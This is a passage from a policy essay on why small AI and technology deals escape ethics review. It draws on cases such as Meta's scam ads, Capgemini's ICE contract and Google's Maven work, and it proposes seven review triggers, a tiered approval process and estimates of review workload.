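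The $28 million was about 0.2% of Meta's monthly revenue. An accountant using the 5% rule of thumb would have ignored it, yet it was enough to stop staff from acting. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because head office can consider a deal too small to examine even though the people selling it value it too much to question it. Capgemini said its American subsidiary brought in less than 2% of even the group's US revenue, but the ICE contract could have nearly tripled the subsidiary's size. Maven was also trivial for Alphabet but potentially important for Google Cloud. GitHub is an exception, because the licence seems to have mattered little to anyone's budget.

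Meta's staff were policing existing advertisers, so the comparison is closest for AI companies with many self-service accounts. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed the "severity and probability" of harm from scam ads (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). Meta can still reply. A fine could reach 6% of its worldwide yearly revenue, 40 times the percentage in the document.

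### The deals nobody hears about

All eight cases became public because something went wrong and somebody talked, so they are a poor sample for judging whether small deals are riskier than large ones. Suppose a company signs 10,000 small deals and 500 large ones, and ten of the small deals and five of the large ones do serious harm. If reporters find all 15, two-thirds of the scandals will involve small deals, even though a large deal was ten times as likely to be harmful (1% against 0.1%). A researcher would also need to count the thousands of small deals that hurt nobody.

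Successful reviews are also missing from the public record. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying others. Microsoft mentioned the denials in a footnote to its 2026 summary without describing them. A refusal like that can prevent a scandal and leave almost nothing to study, so the record probably makes companies' reviews look worse than they are.

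Chief executives' convenient claims of ignorance may also inflate the number of deals that seem to have gone unnoticed. Reporters pay more attention to armies and immigration agencies than to, say, a small lender whose scoring tool wrongly turns people down. The cases are good evidence of how a deal can escape review, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Seven proposed triggers

The following list is a synthesis, assembled from these cases and from existing rules such as Microsoft's and the OECD's. No company is known to use it in this form. A deal or deployment would get a closer check if it met any of these conditions, whatever its price:

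1. The customer has coercive power, as an army, a police force, or an immigration or intelligence agency does.
2. Children will use the product, or someone will use it on them.
3. The use could affect people's liberty, health or livelihood.
4. The use could do harm that nobody can undo.
5. The company will lose sight of the use because of a reseller, a firewall between companies, or software that runs on the customer's own machines.
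6. The use changes, through a contract amendment, a new purpose or a sharp rise in volume.
7. The model is unreleased.

The fifth condition should trigger a review only when at least one other condition is met. Dentists and school districts also buy through resellers, and flagging every reseller sale would give reviewers more cases than they could handle.

Money can still help to decide who looks at a deal, provided the company counts the right sum:

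value for review = the largest of the first payment, the contract ceiling, the expected revenue over the contract's life, and the normal price of the expected use

This gives $365.8 million instead of $4.8 million for Capgemini, and the hoped-for hundreds of millions instead of $9 million for Maven. It also catches the $1 government offers. It misses the GitHub and Siemens deals, which were small by any measure.

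### The triggers against the cases

| Trigger | When it would have fired | Where it would not have | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive customer | GitHub: before the 2016 sale. Capgemini: by 2007, with its first known ICE contracts. Microsoft: by the 2021 meeting. Both Google deals: before signing | Siemens, FoloToy, India | The name of the final user |
| Children | FoloToy: at sign-up, or once its instructions to the model described a toy | The other seven, on what reviewers could have known | A question on the form, or the developer's instructions |
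| Liberty, health or livelihood | Capgemini: before the October 2025 amendment. Microsoft: by early 2022, when engineers expected audio files. Both Google deals: before signing. FoloToy: at the first long test conversation | India; doubtful for GitHub and Siemens | The purpose of the work, or test results |
| Harm nobody can undo | Siemens: before signing in December 2019. Capgemini: before the amendment. Microsoft: by early 2022, if someone asked how the unit used the calls. Both Google deals: before signing | India; doubtful for GitHub and FoloToy | What the customer's whole project does |
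| Loss of sight (with another trigger) | GitHub: 2016. Capgemini: with its first ICE work under the security agreement. Microsoft: 2021. Both Google deals: before signing. India: when Microsoft received the model | Siemens; FoloToy's original account | The sales route and where the product runs |
| Change of use | Capgemini: October 2025. Microsoft: late 2023, when AI use soared. Google's classified agreement: at the amendment. Maven: when it grew. FoloToy: when it began selling toys | GitHub, Siemens, India | Amendments, bills and usage records |
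| Unreleased model | India: before the first user | The other seven | The model's release status |

Every case would have set off at least one trigger, but that is weak evidence that the triggers work, because anyone can write rules that catch cases they already know about. Some of the matches are also uncertain or late. Siemens meets only the fourth trigger, and only if the reviewer considered the coal mine as well as the railway signals, which make trains safer. Growth would have flagged Maven late, because the Pentagon added $100 million to the programme a month after the news broke, according to The Intercept, when Google's staff were already protesting.

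In the Unit 8200 case, Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that French and German human rights laws might lead to orders restricting the cloud service, according to documents that +972 Magazine described. If the customer's government could foresee this, a Microsoft specialist who asked whose data the unit was storing might have foreseen it too.

Meta's case is a fairer test because the list of triggers was not based on it. Scam ads can cost people their savings, and many came through resellers, so the third and fifth triggers would both have fired. But they would have added little, because Meta's systems had already flagged much of the fraud and its staff lacked permission to act on it.

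### Who should decide

A trigger needs somebody to respond to it, and most responses should stay well below the board. Four levels would probably be enough:

1. Automatic screening covers every account and contract. Software checks customers' names, declared uses, sales routes, amendments and growth in use. It also blocks an unreleased model from reaching outside users until reviewers have approved it.
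2. Specialists review whatever the screening flags. They can approve it, add conditions or send it up.
3. An executive who does not earn a bonus on the sale decides the cases in which serious harm remains likely, or in which the specialists and the sales team disagree. The executive records the reasons.
4. The board gets a short report every quarter on those decisions, including refusals, overruled specialists and any work that began without a review. It doesn't approve individual sales.

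GitHub's licence would have gone to an executive in 2016, three years before the protests. The Siemens order would have gone first to a specialist, who would surely have escalated it after learning how controversial the mine was. A specialist would have caught the FoloToy problem by talking to the bear for an hour. The first-level block would have given the safety board the practical power it lacked in the Indian test.

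### How much work this would be

Suppose an AI company screens a million accounts in a year, flags 0.5% of them and spends 30 minutes reviewing each one. Reviewers send 2% of the flagged accounts to an executive. The right-hand column shows what happens if the screening flags 5% instead.

| | 0.5% flagged | 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts to review | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Hours of review | 2,500 | 25,000 |
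| Full-time reviewers, at 1,600 hours a year | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| Cases for an executive | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cases per working day, at 250 days a year | 0.4 | 4 |

At $100 an hour, the wider screening would cost $2.5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Executives' time is scarcer. An executive can manage two difficult decisions a week, but at four a day would start signing without reading, as happens when approval limits are too low.

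The extra flags would also lead to fewer and fewer dangerous accounts. If 100 of the million accounts were dangerous, and the narrow screening caught 80 of them and the wide one 95, the company would spend 22,500 more hours to find 15 more accounts, or 1,500 hours each. That may still be worth it if one of the 15 could get someone killed, but finding them by asking better questions at sign-up would probably take less work.

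Half an hour is enough to look up a toy maker and read the instructions it gives the model, but a military contract needs far more time. Microsoft's sensitive-uses team presumably spends much longer than half an hour on many of its cases.

The company also has to decide what happens while a case is under review. Meta left suspect ads from its favoured Chinese agencies running until a human had checked them, which could take days or never happen. According to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time "to accomplish their objectives". An AI company could let a flagged developer continue with a low limit on use, which would allow a student to finish a project but stop a toy maker from supplying thousands of homes. It should not sign a negotiated contract until the review is finished.

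Reviewing a random sample of accounts that the screening had not flagged would help with the selection problem. Checking 1,000 of them would take 500 hours. If reviewers found no dangerous accounts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 in a million, by a standard rule of thumb. But finding even two or three would be a clear sign that the triggers were missing dangerous accounts.

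### Objections

The calculation addresses much of the complaint about cost and delay, at least if the screening stays narrow. Honest customers would still lose time, and some would go elsewhere. Urgent requests can be reviewed too, since Microsoft approved some and refused others within weeks of the October attack.

Customer privacy, which Friedman defended in the GitHub memo, is a more serious concern. But most of the triggers don't require developers to explain what they are building. A company can find a customer's name, sales route and growth in use in its own records, as Microsoft did in its second inquiry. The third and fourth triggers are more intrusive because the company has to ask about purpose. It could limit those questions to customers who already meet another condition, although it would then miss some harmful uses by ordinary businesses.

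Respecting privacy also means that some harm will stay hidden. A senior Microsoft source told The Guardian that the company had instructed Israeli officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. Sources in Unit 8200 said officers had used the stored calls to identify such targets. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its systems can set such a condition, but has to take the customer's word that it is being kept.

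The triggers only partly deal with customers and staff who lie or keep quiet, as some employees of Microsoft's Israeli office may have done. Consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese advertisers could use AI to forge the documents it asked for. Beijing Tengze, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, had a registered address that did not exist, according to Reuters reporting reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes. A visit would have revealed that. Visits are realistic for a top-200 customer, but hardly for a developer who spends $50 a month. Comparing what customers declare with their bills and patterns of use would catch some of the others, but a careful liar with a small account would probably get through.

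One company's triggers also can't stop a competitor from taking the sale. Globes reported in May 2026 that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud work from Microsoft to Amazon and Google. Those two companies are also believed to have accepted terms that make it harder for them to cancel. Another supplier took over Maven, and ICE kept access to Capgemini's former subsidiary. A refusal can still delay the customer and keep the company's own staff out of the work, but it may not reduce the harm to victims.

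However, lax companies can attract customers that others turn away. Meta's consultants found that TikTok was stricter with Chinese advertisers and that Google checked their identities thoroughly, while advertisers regarded Meta's enforcement as inconsistent. If most sellers asked the same questions, dangerous customers would have fewer companies to buy from. Getting sellers to do this takes a law or a shared standard, which no company can create alone.

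Triggers also can't stop executives from overruling the process, much as Google's leaders overrode staff objections to the classified agreement. At Meta, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese ad revenue in the second half of 2024. According to a document from late that year, the team was then "asked to pause" after "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

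The directors would at least learn from a written decision and a quarterly report that an executive had overruled the specialists. They could then object, ask for conditions or replace the executive. But directors who want the revenue as much as the executives do will probably let the decision stand.
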